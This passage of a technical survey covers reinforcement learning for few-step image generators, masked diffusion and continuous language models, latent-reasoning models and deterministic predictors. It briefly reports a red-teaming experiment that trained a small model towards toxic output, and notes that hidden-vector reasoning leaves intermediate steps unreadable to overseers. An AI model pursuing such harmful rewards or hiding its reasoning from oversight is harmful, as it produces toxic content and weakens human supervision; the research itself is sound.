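|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 63% | 59% | 4.07 |
| Four-step student | 4 | 61% | 55% | 4.05 |
| TDM-R1, trained on GenEval | 4 | 92% | 59% | 4.07 |
| TDM-R1, trained on text | 4 | 67% | 95% | 4.11 |

TDM-R1 comes close to Flow-GRPO's 95% on GenEval with the same base model, but its finished model needs only 4 evaluations per image instead of 80, with no loss of measured quality. Its counting score rose from 49% to 88%, which is good evidence that a learned reward model can stand in for a non-differentiable reward.

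The stand-in has to keep learning, because freezing it slowed progress and lowered the final score, perhaps because the generator's images drifted away from those the stand-in had trained on. Noisy sampling paths also slowed learning. When Luo and colleagues instead added a standard diffusion reinforcement-learning loss to the distillation loss, the images became blurry, because such losses train the generator towards an average guess. The drawback of TDM-R1 is complexity, since it trains the generator, the stand-in and a network that tracks the generator's score at the same time.

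### Weighting the average-velocity target

A simpler approach adapts the reward-weighted training loss to average velocities. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) did this for DiffusionNFT, and Tang, Xie and Lin (2026), in *MeanFlowAdvantage*, built on it with a different loss. Both use an identity that follows from differentiating the definition of average velocity:

$$v=u+(t-s)\,\frac{du}{dt},$$

where the derivative follows the sample along its path. A trainer can add noise to a finished image, take the usual velocity target $x_1-x_0$, and subtract the correction to get a target for the average velocity:

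$$\bar u=(x_1-x_0)-(t-s)\,d.$$

Here $d$ is an estimate of $du/dt$ from the model that generated the image. Up to a weight that depends on time, the loss is

$$A\,\|u_\theta-\bar u\|^2+\gamma\,\|u_\theta-u_{\text{old}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|u_\theta-u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 ,$$

and for a single image it is smallest at

$$u^*=u_{\text{old}}+\frac{A\,(\bar u-u_{\text{old}})+\lambda\,(u_{\text{ref}}-u_{\text{old}})}{A+\gamma+\lambda}.$$

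Training moves the model towards the image's target if the advantage is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative. Tang and colleagues limit $A$ to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma=1.1$, so the denominator is always positive and the loss has a minimum. They prove that, under idealised conditions and without the reference term, the loss is equivalent to ordinary MeanFlow training on images drawn in proportion to $(\gamma+A)\,p_{\text{old}}$. An image with $A=1$ then has 21 times the weight of one with $A=-1$.

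Half of the training examples use $s=t$, which keeps the instantaneous velocity accurate, and the rest use longer intervals like those the sampler jumps across. When Tang and colleagues trained only on $s=t$, the model collapsed after about 670 updates. It collapsed within a few dozen updates when they used only positive advantages, much as Zheng and colleagues saw without bad samples. Removing the correction $d$ did less harm, lowering the average training reward from 1.55 to 1.51.

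They also tested the method on promoters, stretches of DNA that help control when genes are active. A generator produced sequences of 1,024 bases in a single step, each meant to have a target pattern of activity. A neural network called Sei predicted each sequence's regulatory profile, and the reward was based on the squared error between that prediction and the target's profile. For each target, the model generated eight sequences and learned from their relative rewards.

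The average error across three runs fell from 0.0714 to 0.0482. MeanFlowNFT reached 0.0471, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The similarity between the sequences' short patterns and those of real promoters rose from 0.928 to 0.953, even though training did not reward it. These are predictions by the network that supplied the reward, and nobody tested the sequences in cells.

In a second experiment, the one-step generator learned from a slower ten-step teacher that used Sei for guidance. Over four runs, the new loss gave an average error of 0.0469, compared with 0.0584 for MeanFlowNFT's loss. MeanFlowNFT scales the target by the size of the teacher's improvement, so the student barely changes when the improvement is small. MeanFlowAdvantage uses nearly the full target in each case and uses the advantage mainly to set the strength of each update.

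### Speed and quality after training

Tang and colleagues evaluated several versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same prompts and scoring software. MeanFlowNFT and MeanFlowAdvantage started from the distilled model AnyFlow.

| Model | Steps | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 40 | 1.43 | 23.55 | 13.9 | 64% |
| AnyFlow, before reinforcement learning | 4 | 1.11 | 22.48 | 12.1 | 45% |
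| TDM-R1 | 4 | 1.44 | 22.80 | 13.5 | 62% |
| MeanFlowNFT | 4 | 1.45 | 23.50 | 13.7 | 63% |
| MeanFlowAdvantage | 4 | 1.45 | 23.63 | 13.9 | 63% |

The few-step models score almost as well as the many-step models on these measures, with a tenth of the sampling steps. The table is less useful for ranking the algorithms, because only the last two models shared a starting point, training rewards and training loop, and their scores are almost the same. In *MeanFlowNFT*'s separate evaluation, the reward-tilted model scored only 30% on text, compared with 40% for plain distribution matching distillation. The reward-tilted model may have traded some accuracy for its high preference scores.

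Lin and colleagues provide a better comparison of algorithms, with seven implementations in one codebase for images and video. Methods that use the reward's gradient worked best when that gradient was available and practical to compute, and ReFL alone was a strong baseline. This makes sense because ReFL's main weakness with ordinary samplers was scoring a blurry guess, whereas a few-step model is meant to produce a finished image when it jumps to the end. For other rewards, methods like DiffusionNFT generally reached high scores in the fewest iterations.

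Li and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result when they applied DiffusionNFT's loss to the average velocity without the derivative correction. MeanFlow's text accuracy rose only from 35% to 36%. Their result shows that the unadapted loss can fail, but it is not a fair test of Flow-Map GRPO against MeanFlowNFT.

### What remains of a policy with one step

*Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) states that fine-tuning methods built on iterative generation cannot be applied directly to one-step models. The four methods here differ in how much they depend on multiple steps.

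| Method | Source of variation | With only one step |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-Map GRPO | Starting noise, and resampling after every jump but the last | No step has a probability to train |
| Reward-tilted distribution matching | Starting noise, and fresh noise at every step but the last | The policy-gradient term disappears and reward backpropagation remains |
| TDM-R1 | Starting noise | Still applies in principle, though its tests used four steps |
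| MeanFlowAdvantage | Starting noise | Works, as the promoter experiment showed |

A one-step generator still gives varied outputs, but their probabilities are hard to compute. TDM-R1 and MeanFlowAdvantage do not need these probabilities, since they use the outputs only to find out which are better.

Image quality with one step is a separate problem. The MeanFlowAdvantage image model, which trained on four-step rollouts, scored 1.45 on ImageReward with four steps, 1.38 with two and 0.49 with one. Its text accuracy fell from 63% with four steps to 14% with one.

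A trainer who wants a policy gradient for a one-step generator can move the policy to the starting noise. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, freeze the generator $g$ and train a small flow model to produce noise from the distribution

$$q^*(z)\propto q_{\text{Gaussian}}(z)\,e^{r(g(z))/\alpha}.$$

All noises that lead to the same image receive the same extra weight, so the images follow exactly the distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, even if the generator has no inverse. The noise model is a flow with an intractable likelihood, so Shin and colleagues train it with an ELBO-based policy gradient.

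The experiments used two image generators and rewarded either a high predicted aesthetic score or a small compressed file size. With one sampling step, training the noise model raised both rewards, while applying Flow-GRPO directly to the generator brought little or no improvement. With four steps, Flow-GRPO raised the rewards but greatly reduced the images' variety and agreement with the prompt. Training the noise model, which leaves the generator frozen, preserved both better. The noise model also matched methods that search for a good starting noise separately for each image, which took 16 to 205 times as much computation per image.

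## Language models without token-by-token probabilities

Ordinary language models suit policy gradients because they sample tokens at random with known probabilities. Some newer text models lack one or both of these properties, in exchange for speed or shorter reasoning. Masked diffusion models sample tokens but can fill them in in different orders, which makes the probability of a whole answer intractable. Continuous autoregressive models generate random vectors whose probability density can't be computed. Models that reason in hidden vectors compute their intermediate steps deterministically, so those steps have no sampling probabilities.

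### Answers written in any order

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of mask symbols. At each step the network predicts a distribution over tokens for every masked position, and the sampler fills in a few of them, often those where the network is most confident. LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, works this way.

The same answer can come about along many paths. An answer of 100 tokens, written one at a time, has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, and its probability is a sum over all of them. As in DDPO, a trainer can instead differentiate the probability of the path that produced the answer:

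$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{path})=\sum_{t}\sum_{l\in S_t}\log\pi_\theta\big(x^{l}\mid x_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the partly masked text before step $t$ and $S_t$ is the set of positions that the sampler fills at that step. Wang, Turok and colleagues (2026), in *d2*, derive a GRPO objective from this formula, which treats the choice of positions as given.

Each term in the sum is easy to compute, but each step needs its own pass through the network. An ordinary language model can score a whole answer in one pass because each token attends only to earlier ones, so later tokens don't change earlier predictions. In LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so each new token changes the predictions everywhere. Scoring an answer of 256 tokens, written two at a time, takes 128 passes, and training has to backpropagate through all of them.

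### Cheaper estimates and their biases

Zhao and colleagues' d1, from 2025, estimates an answer's probability in a single pass. Its reinforcement-learning method, diffu-GRPO, masks the whole answer and scores every token at once. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "New York" or "Los Angeles" and fills in one word at a time. Once it has written "New", it always continues with "York", so the true probability of "New York" is one half. But when the whole answer is masked, each word has a probability of one half, and the one-pass estimate multiplies these to get one quarter. It also gives one quarter to "New Angeles", which the model never writes. The estimate therefore trains the network on an input that it receives only at the first step, and not on how to continue a partly written answer.

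The ELBO takes partial answers into account. For a masked model, it is the average log-probability of the answer over all orders, each equally likely:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{l}\log p_\theta\big(x^{\sigma(l)}\mid x^{\sigma(1)},\dots,x^{\sigma(l-1)}\big)\Big].$$

A trainer can estimate the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on an answer's log-probability by masking random parts of the finished answer and scoring the hidden tokens. DiffuCoder, a masked diffusion model for code, uses this estimate in a policy gradient. The ELBO assumes that tokens are generated in a random order, but a sampler may start with the positions where the model is most confident. The ELBO then scores the answer under a different procedure from the one that generated it. Wang and colleagues add that the error in the bound can destabilise training.

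Their own method for models like LLaDA, d2-StepMerge, stays closer to the real path. It cuts the path into $N$ segments and uses one pass for each, scoring all the tokens in a segment from the text at the start of that segment. With $N=1$ this is diffu-GRPO, and with one segment per step it is exact. At $N=16$, each pass in the 256-token example covers 8 steps and 16 tokens. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound falls as $N$ grows. The bound is loose, since it stays above zero even when every step has its own pass and the error is zero.

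A second method, d2-AnyOrder, computes the exact path probability in one pass, but only if the model generates text under a restriction. Each token already written may attend only to itself and to tokens written earlier, and masks may not attend to one another. The trainer can then give the model the finished answer together with a full set of masks, and each mask predicts its token from exactly the text that was visible during generation. LLaDA was not trained under this restriction. When Wang and colleagues applied the calculation to it anyway, the average log-probability per token was −3.05 instead of −0.13, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 5% instead of 88%.

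### Reasoning results for masked models

The table compares versions of LLaDA on two kinds of logic puzzle and two mathematics benchmarks. LLaDA 1.5 uses a low-variance form of DPO, and wd1 replaces the probability ratio with a reward-weighted likelihood but keeps the one-pass estimate.

| Model | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 11.8% | 19.9% | 75.7% | 35.4% |
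| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.5% | 23.4% | 78.6% | 36.8% |
| d1 | 22.1% | 42.2% | 82.1% | 40.2% |
| wd1 | 25.2% | 51.2% | 82.3% | 39.0% |
| d2-StepMerge | 91.9% | 56.6% | 85.0% | 41.6% |

The Sudoku result stands out, but the estimator may not explain all of it. Wang and colleagues took the d1 and wd1 figures from the original papers, so the training runs differ in more than the estimator. On Dream 7B, another masked model, they ran both estimators themselves. The one-pass estimate raised Sudoku accuracy from 14% to 79%, and StepMerge raised it to 91%. Training with a badly biased estimate can evidently still improve a model a great deal. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the one-pass estimate raised Dream's accuracy from 71% to 73%, and StepMerge raised it to 80%.

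More accurate estimates helped up to a point. On Sudoku, training with small values of $N$ did not work reliably, while $N=16$ did about as well as 32 or 64 with much less computation. Better estimates also seemed to help with longer outputs. After training on programs of up to 256 tokens, both methods scored 39% on the coding benchmark HumanEval at that length. When the limit doubled to 512 tokens, StepMerge scored 41% and the one-pass method scored 35%, below the model's 38% before this training.

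Wang and colleagues tested the exact estimate on models built for any-order generation. It raised the GSM8K accuracy of a version of Qwen3-1.7B from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63% with the same computation. In a red-teaming test, they rewarded a small model for toxic text, on a scale where 0 is about the maximum. The exact estimate raised the score from −9.2 to −0.7, and StepMerge reached −1.5. The exact estimate needs one pass where StepMerge used eight, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also shows a better likelihood estimate is equally useful to someone with a harmful reward.

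### CALM can be sampled but not scored

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a model that generates several tokens at once by generating a continuous vector. A softmax layer cannot directly generate four tokens at once, because it computes a probability for every possible output and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{18}$ possible groups of four. In CALM, a small autoencoder compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens correctly.

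A transformer summarises the text so far in a hidden state. A small network called the generative head combines that state with random noise to produce the next vector in a single step. The autoencoder then turns the vector into four tokens, which become part of the next input.

Drawing a sample from the head is easy, but the head has no practical inverse, so the density of its vectors can't be computed in practice. A group of four tokens does have a probability, but computing it means adding up the probability of all the noise that produces those tokens.

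The usual training loss for language models needs that probability, so Shao and colleagues use a loss based only on distances. For a target vector $y$ and independent samples $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ from the head, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|-\mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x''\| .$$

The first term pulls samples towards the target, and the second keeps them from all becoming the same. The expected loss is lowest only when the head's distribution matches that of the data.

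Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's predictions, also needs replacing because it is calculated from likelihood. Shao and colleagues instead use a score equal to how often samples match the real text minus how often two samples match each other. They also found a way to lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely outputs more likely, without calculating probabilities. For a temperature of one half, the sampler draws twice and keeps the result only if both draws agree. Two outputs with probabilities of 60% and 40% then appear 69% and 31% of the time.

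Counting matches can estimate a probability, but it cannot supply the policy gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters will usually leave every draw decoding to the same tokens and the count unchanged. Shao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually raises the log-probability of rewarded samples, which CALM cannot compute, and that distillation based on KL divergence has the same problem. DPO and the exact KL penalty also require log-probabilities, so they are unavailable too.

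CALM also blocks reward backpropagation by converting each vector into discrete tokens before continuing. When Shao and colleagues fed the vectors straight back instead, their prediction score fell from 4.70 to 3.25. A developer could still fine-tune CALM on its best outputs, since the distance loss needs only examples. A developer could also switch to a flow-matching head, which has known substitutes for the likelihood, such as the ELBO. Shao and colleagues tested a flow-matching head that came close to its best performance in four steps, although the one-step head eventually did better.

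CALM's appeal is efficiency. A version with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, close to an ordinary transformer's 6.05, and used 44% less computation in training and 34% less in generation. Shao and colleagues left adapting reinforcement learning to CALM for future work.

### Coconut's hidden steps

A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps, and much of that text serves grammar more than calculation. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the writing. It takes the network's final hidden vector and feeds it back as the next input:

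$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1}),\qquad t=1,\dots,T .$$

After $T$ such steps the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. A related approach, soft thinking, feeds back an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In both cases the prompt determines every hidden step, so no step has a probability that training could raise or lower.

The answer tokens still have probabilities, which raises the possibility of rewarding only those. By the chain rule, the gradient of an answer's log-probability has two parts:

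$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h_T)\Big|_{h_T\,\text{fixed}}+\Big(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{h_T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h_T).$$

The second part carries the reward on the answer back through all the hidden steps, much as backpropagation trains the deterministic hidden units in Williams's networks. This can train the hidden steps as long as the sampled answers differ.

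*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) reports a case where all 32 rollouts for each prompt were identical, so every advantage was zero and the model stayed at its original accuracy. Jung attributes this to the deterministic hidden steps. But if the written answers were identical too, decoding must have been greedy or close to it, and sampling the answers at a higher temperature might have restored some variation.

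*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that, with deterministic hidden steps and rewards that acted only on the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged 42.8% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for ordinary GRPO on written reasoning and 21.2% for written reasoning before training. This is good evidence that answer-only training works, but the "answer" here includes more than a final number. In the main setup, the model takes 64 hidden steps and then writes ordinary text, within a total limit of 2,048, so most of the reasoning may still be in tokens.

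The disadvantage of deterministic hidden steps appears when the model gets several attempts. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 62.1% of problems, below the 64.0% for written reasoning before any training. Every attempt at a problem starts from the same hidden reasoning, so if that reasoning is based on a misreading of the question, sampling different answers mostly produces different continuations of the same mistake. The gradient can adjust the hidden path to make a correct answer found by chance more likely, but the model never tries a second path that might work better.

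### Varying the hidden path with dropout

Jung adds variation with dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units in the parts of the network where it applies. Each rollout gets its own mask of switched-off units, which stays the same through all six hidden steps. The trainer stores the random seed and uses it to recreate the mask during the update, so the gradient applies to the same hidden path that received the reward.

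The method samples a mask and then an answer, but it needs only the probability of the answer given the mask. The mask's distribution drops out of the gradient, as the starting noise does in an ODE sampler, but here the answer tokens still have probabilities that depend on the hidden path. Jung proves that the result is the correct policy gradient, up to a scaling factor from GRPO's group mean. The proof assumes that the model samples its answer tokens, so it does not cover near-greedy decoding.

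In the experiments, a Coconut version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 27.3% to 29.0% on GSM8K. That gain may partly reflect the training data, which included GSM-Hard, a set of GSM8K's test questions with larger numbers. The gains on two other arithmetic benchmarks, from 41.7% to 44.0% and from 61.7% to 64.7%, are better evidence. All three gains are small compared with the loss from Coconut training, before which the same base model scored 62.5% on GSM8K.

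Jung also switches dropout off after training, so the deployed model differs from the randomised one whose outputs were rewarded. The same mismatch occurs when an image model is trained with an SDE sampler and deployed with an ODE sampler.

### Random mixtures of tokens

Reinforcement learning can train the hidden steps directly if each has its own likelihood. The simplest way to provide one is to add Gaussian noise to each vector, as Butt and colleagues' Soft Tokens method did in 2025. The noisy vector then has a Gaussian density centered on the original.

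LEPO randomises the mixture of tokens instead. If the model gives token $k$ a probability of $\pi_k$, LEPO draws independent noise $\epsilon_k$ from a Gumbel distribution and uses the weights

$$z_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+\epsilon_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+\epsilon_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

The next input is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these weights. As the temperature $\tau$ falls towards zero, one weight approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary token sampling. Zhou and colleagues chose temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5, at which several tokens can have substantial weight in the same step.

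Each hidden step contributes $A\sum_k z_k\log\pi_k$ to the objective in place of the mixture's log-density, where $A$ is the rollout's advantage. The derivative of the sum with respect to the network's raw output for token $k$ is $z_k-\pi_k$. A rollout with positive advantage therefore moves the model's probabilities $\pi$ towards the mixture $z$ it used, and one with negative advantage moves them away. The resulting update equals the policy gradient when the mixture is a single token, and is otherwise a sensible substitute.

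Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the same six benchmarks.

| Reasoning and training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Written, before training | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Written, GRPO | 43.5% | 67.6% |
| Deterministic hidden steps, reward on the answer | 42.8% | 62.1% |
| Soft Tokens | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| LEPO | 45.3% | 69.5% |

LEPO beats the deterministic version by much more with 32 attempts than with one, as expected if the benefit comes from trying different paths. It beats ordinary GRPO by only about two points, and Zhou and colleagues tuned LEPO's settings on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks. When they replaced the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise, training rewards fell below GRPO's.

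Replacing written reasoning with mixtures of tokens also makes the model harder to oversee, because a person can no longer read the intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest reading the most heavily weighted token at each step, but this gives only an approximate account of the reasoning.

### Three instabilities

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning on hidden steps so often fails. It starts from a model that has already learned to reason in token mixtures. Training this model with standard GRPO consistently collapsed. Soft-GRPO, an earlier method that uses the density of the Gumbel noise as its likelihood, brought little improvement or made the model worse. *Latent-GRPO* identifies three causes.

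Random noise can produce a vector unlike any the network has learned to interpret, and the output may then become chaotic and never end. Keeping such rollouts in the group distorts the mean that the others are compared with. The remedy is to set the advantage of any rollout that reaches the length limit to zero and exclude it from the group's mean and standard deviation.

**Updates that oppose the advantage.** Under Soft-GRPO, the push on a token's log-probability is proportional to

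$$A\,\big(1-e^{-\Delta}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is initially the noise that the token received. Gumbel noise is negative about 37% of the time. When it is, a successful rollout lowers the token's probability and a failed one raises it. *Latent-GRPO* treats this as a mismatch between exploration and optimisation.

In theory, a policy gradient should do this. Negative noise gives a token less weight, so if the rollout succeeded, that is some evidence that the token should have less weight. Over many draws, the factor in brackets averages to zero, as a correct estimator requires. A more convincing objection is that adding the same noise to every token changes the mixture's computed likelihood without changing the mixture itself, which makes the gradient noisier.

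The remedy is to clip the noise and shift it until every value is positive. The mixtures keep the same weights after the shift, and training flips the sign of the gradient if an update pushes $\Delta$ below zero. The result is no longer a true likelihood, but without the clipping and shifting, accuracy dropped sharply and training eventually collapsed.

**Averaging correct solutions.** Suppose two rollouts solve an equation correctly, one by factoring and the other by substitution. An ordinary language model can make both openings likely and still pick one. A model that feeds back a single vector may learn a blend of the two that doesn't lead to a solution. Gaussian robot policies have the same problem when several poses are plausible. The risk is greatest at the first hidden step, where all rollouts share the same prompt. *Latent-GRPO* therefore lets only one correct rollout, the one with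 the highest average likelihood, update the first step. Removing this restriction hurt performance more on hard problems than on easy ones.

The table shows average accuracy, with the average length of the reasoning in brackets. The easy problems are school arithmetic, given to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the hard ones are competition mathematics and science questions, given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

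| Method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GRPO | 58.0% (94) | 37.5% (5,466) |
| Token mixtures, before reinforcement learning | 50.5% (20) | 27.0% (1,309) |
| Token mixtures, Soft-GRPO | 50.7% (20) | 24.4% (1,491) |
| Token mixtures, Latent-GRPO | 58.3% (21) | 41.7% (1,649) |

Among the methods here, this one has the strongest results for reinforcement learning on hidden steps, because the model beats written reasoning on hard problems with less than a third of the steps. Those scores come from running the model without noise. On the AIME competition problems, adding noise made single attempts less accurate but let the model search more widely. On the 2024 problems, the model solved 26.7% without noise, while with noise at least one of 64 attempts was correct on up to 50.0%. The model trained on written reasoning reached 23.3% with 64 attempts.

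### A fitted Gaussian

A Coconut model feeds back raw hidden vectors, so it has no token probabilities to perturb. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, use dropout to vary the hidden path, as Jung does, but also give each hidden step a likelihood. Their method, SLPO, repeats each step four times with different dropout masks and computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the resulting vectors. It then scores the vector $h$ from the rollout as if it had come from a Gaussian:

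$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(h)=-\frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{\|h-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. A good rollout pulls the mean towards the vector that it used. Dropout does not really produce Gaussian vectors with equal spread in every direction, so this is a surrogate. You and colleagues prove that the update is close to the true gradient if the surrogate's gradient is close to that of the real log-likelihood, which leaves open how close it is in practice. They also set a minimum variance, because otherwise training could raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking the spread to nothing.

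SLPO also lets the model vary the length of its reasoning. After each hidden step, a small added network outputs a probability of stopping. The probability of stopping at a given step has an exact formula, so the reward can train the length of the reasoning along with its content.

You et al. applied SLPO to Coconut and to CODI, a model that learned hidden reasoning by distillation from written reasoning. With 8 or 16 random attempts, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were much smaller for a single run without dropout. For the Llama version of CODI, average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.0% in a single run and from 60.6% to 62.2% with 16 attempts. The GPT-2 version gained less than 0.1 points in a single run while using nearly twice as many hidden steps. Harder problems got longer reasoning, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

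SLPO also works on token mixtures. On GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 46.7%, compared with 45.6% for GRPO and 40.6% for LEPO. LEPO's advantage over GRPO on larger models may therefore not hold at every scale.

### Hidden steps with an exact likelihood

Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, build the randomness and the likelihood into the model from the start. Their model, NF-CoT, draws each hidden thought $u_i$ from a Gaussian whose mean and spread the language model computes from the prompt $q$ and the earlier thoughts:

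$$p_\theta(u_{1:K}\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal N\big(u_i;\ \mu_\theta(q,u_{<i}),\ \sigma_\theta^2(q,u_{<i})\big).$$

The chain rule applies as in an ordinary language model, with Gaussians in place of token distributions. The log-probability of a rollout is the log-probability of its thoughts plus that of its answer tokens. Both can be computed exactly, so GRPO can be used without a surrogate for the log-probability.

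It is difficult to find thoughts that simple Gaussians can describe. During supervised training, an encoder compresses written reasoning into 64 vectors, and a normalizing flow (an invertible network with a computable density) maps these vectors to the thoughts. The change-of-variables rule adds the logarithm of a determinant to the log-likelihood. Each output depends only on the corresponding vector and those before it, so the determinant is a product of diagonal entries and takes little work to compute. Tu and colleagues freeze this mapping during reinforcement learning and skip it when the model generates, so the policy works directly with $u$.

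In tests of NF-CoT on five coding benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 68.8% with supervised training, and to 70.1% after 150 steps of GRPO with rewards from running the code. All five scores improved during GRPO, but it added only 1.3 of the 14.3 percentage points gained on average. The sampled thoughts lead to different solutions. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the share of problems solved before reinforcement learning rose from 78.3% with one attempt to 97.5% with 128.

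An exact likelihood thus makes policy gradients straightforward for hidden reasoning, but developers have to design the model to provide one. Dropout-GRPO and SLPO can start from an existing Coconut model, but they require training a randomised version of it or relying on an approximate likelihood.

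## Predictors that return a single answer

Many models sample nothing, unlike language models with deterministic hidden steps, which still sample their written answers. A forecasting model returns one number for tomorrow's demand, a vision model labels every pixel in an image, and an encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for search or classification. Each of these models has only one possible output for a given input, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and no probabilities to put in its ratio.

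### When supervised gradients suffice

A developer can still score these models with a reward. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$, training can maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[R(f_\theta(x),x)\big].$$

If the reward is a smooth function of the prediction, backpropagation gives the gradient, as it does for an ODE sampler. This is ordinary supervised training with the negative reward as the loss.

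Supervised training works poorly when the reward changes in jumps. Suppose a depot books one van for every 100 parcels it expects, rounding up, and the reward is 1 if it books the right number and 0 otherwise. On Monday the forecast is 95 and the true number is 105, so the depot is a van short. On Tuesday the forecast is 60 and the true number is 70, so the booking is still right. The squared error is the same on both days. The reward is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, but its slope is zero on both days, because changing either forecast by one parcel would not change the booking.

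*Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, 2023) studies problems of this kind, in which an optimiser turns predictions into decisions such as delivery routes or production schedules.

### Task rewards for vision models

In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) applied REINFORCE to computer vision, choosing models that define a likelihood. Their object detector outputs boxes as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model outputs text, with each coordinate rounded to one of 1,000 values. For each image, they sampled two outputs and adjusted the probability of the first, using the second's reward as the baseline.

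Rewarding the detector for finding objects and penalizing duplicate boxes raised its average recall from 54.4% to 68.4%. Mean average precision, which also depends on how well the model ranks its boxes, rose from 39.2% to 54.3%, although a supervised loss for the confidence scores contributed to that gain. On panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, the standard quality score rose from 43.1% to 46.1%.

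Pinto and colleagues trained on random samples but measured these results with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The improvements therefore carried over to a deterministic model. They note that the method requires only a model whose sample likelihoods can be optimised with gradients. A detector that outputs box coordinates directly as numbers does not meet that condition.

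### Scoring every candidate answer

If there are only a few possible answers, a softmax layer can give each one a probability. *GRPO-RM* (Xu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. It adds a small network that turns the embedding into probabilities for $c$ classes, and it treats the full list of classes as the group instead of sampling a group of answers.

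Each class earns a reward of $c$ if it is correct and 0 otherwise, minus its current probability. For example, if $c = 3$ and three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the second correct, the rewards are −0.5, 2.7 and −0.2. The GRPO advantages are then −0.81, 1.41 and −0.60, so training penalizes the more probable wrong class more than the other.

This differs from a policy gradient because every class counts equally, however improbable it is. With a reward of 1 for the correct class $k$ and 0 for the rest, expected reward is just $p_k$, and its gradient is

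$$\nabla_\theta\, p_k=p_k\,\nabla_\theta\log p_k .$$

The right-hand side is the usual supervised classification gradient multiplied by $p_k$. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 1%, the exact policy gradient is 100 times smaller than the supervised one. Turning a label into a reward weakens learning where the model is most wrong. GRPO-RM's equal weighting avoids this.

Xu and colleagues tested the embeddings by freezing the trained encoder and fitting a new classifier to its output. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

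| Dataset | Original encoder | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| STL-10 | 15.7% | 43.4% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet | 74.3% | 74.5% | 76.2% |

The gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are large, but the difference on STL-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. The original encoder does much better on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10's ten, which is puzzling. The setup may have handled small images badly, which makes it harder to know how far the gains would carry over. Removing the penalty on probabilities lowered accuracy to 62.2% on Tiny-ImageNet but raised it to 77.0% on ImageNet.

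The rewards come from the same labels that supervised fine-tuning uses, so this experiment is evidence for a different classification loss and did not need reinforcement learning to use the feedback. The construction would be more useful for a reward that a single label cannot express, such as different penalties for different mistakes. The model could then compute the expected reward $\sum_i p_i r_i$ and differentiate it exactly, with no sampling noise, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a reward.

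Enumeration also stops working when the output has many parts. A map of 128 by 128 positions, each with 21 possible labels, can be labelled in about $10^{21{,}663}$ ways. Xu and colleagues can classify each position separately because their reward is separate for each position. This method would not work for a reward that depends on the whole map. Pinto and colleagues could use such a reward because their model sampled the map as 256 tokens.

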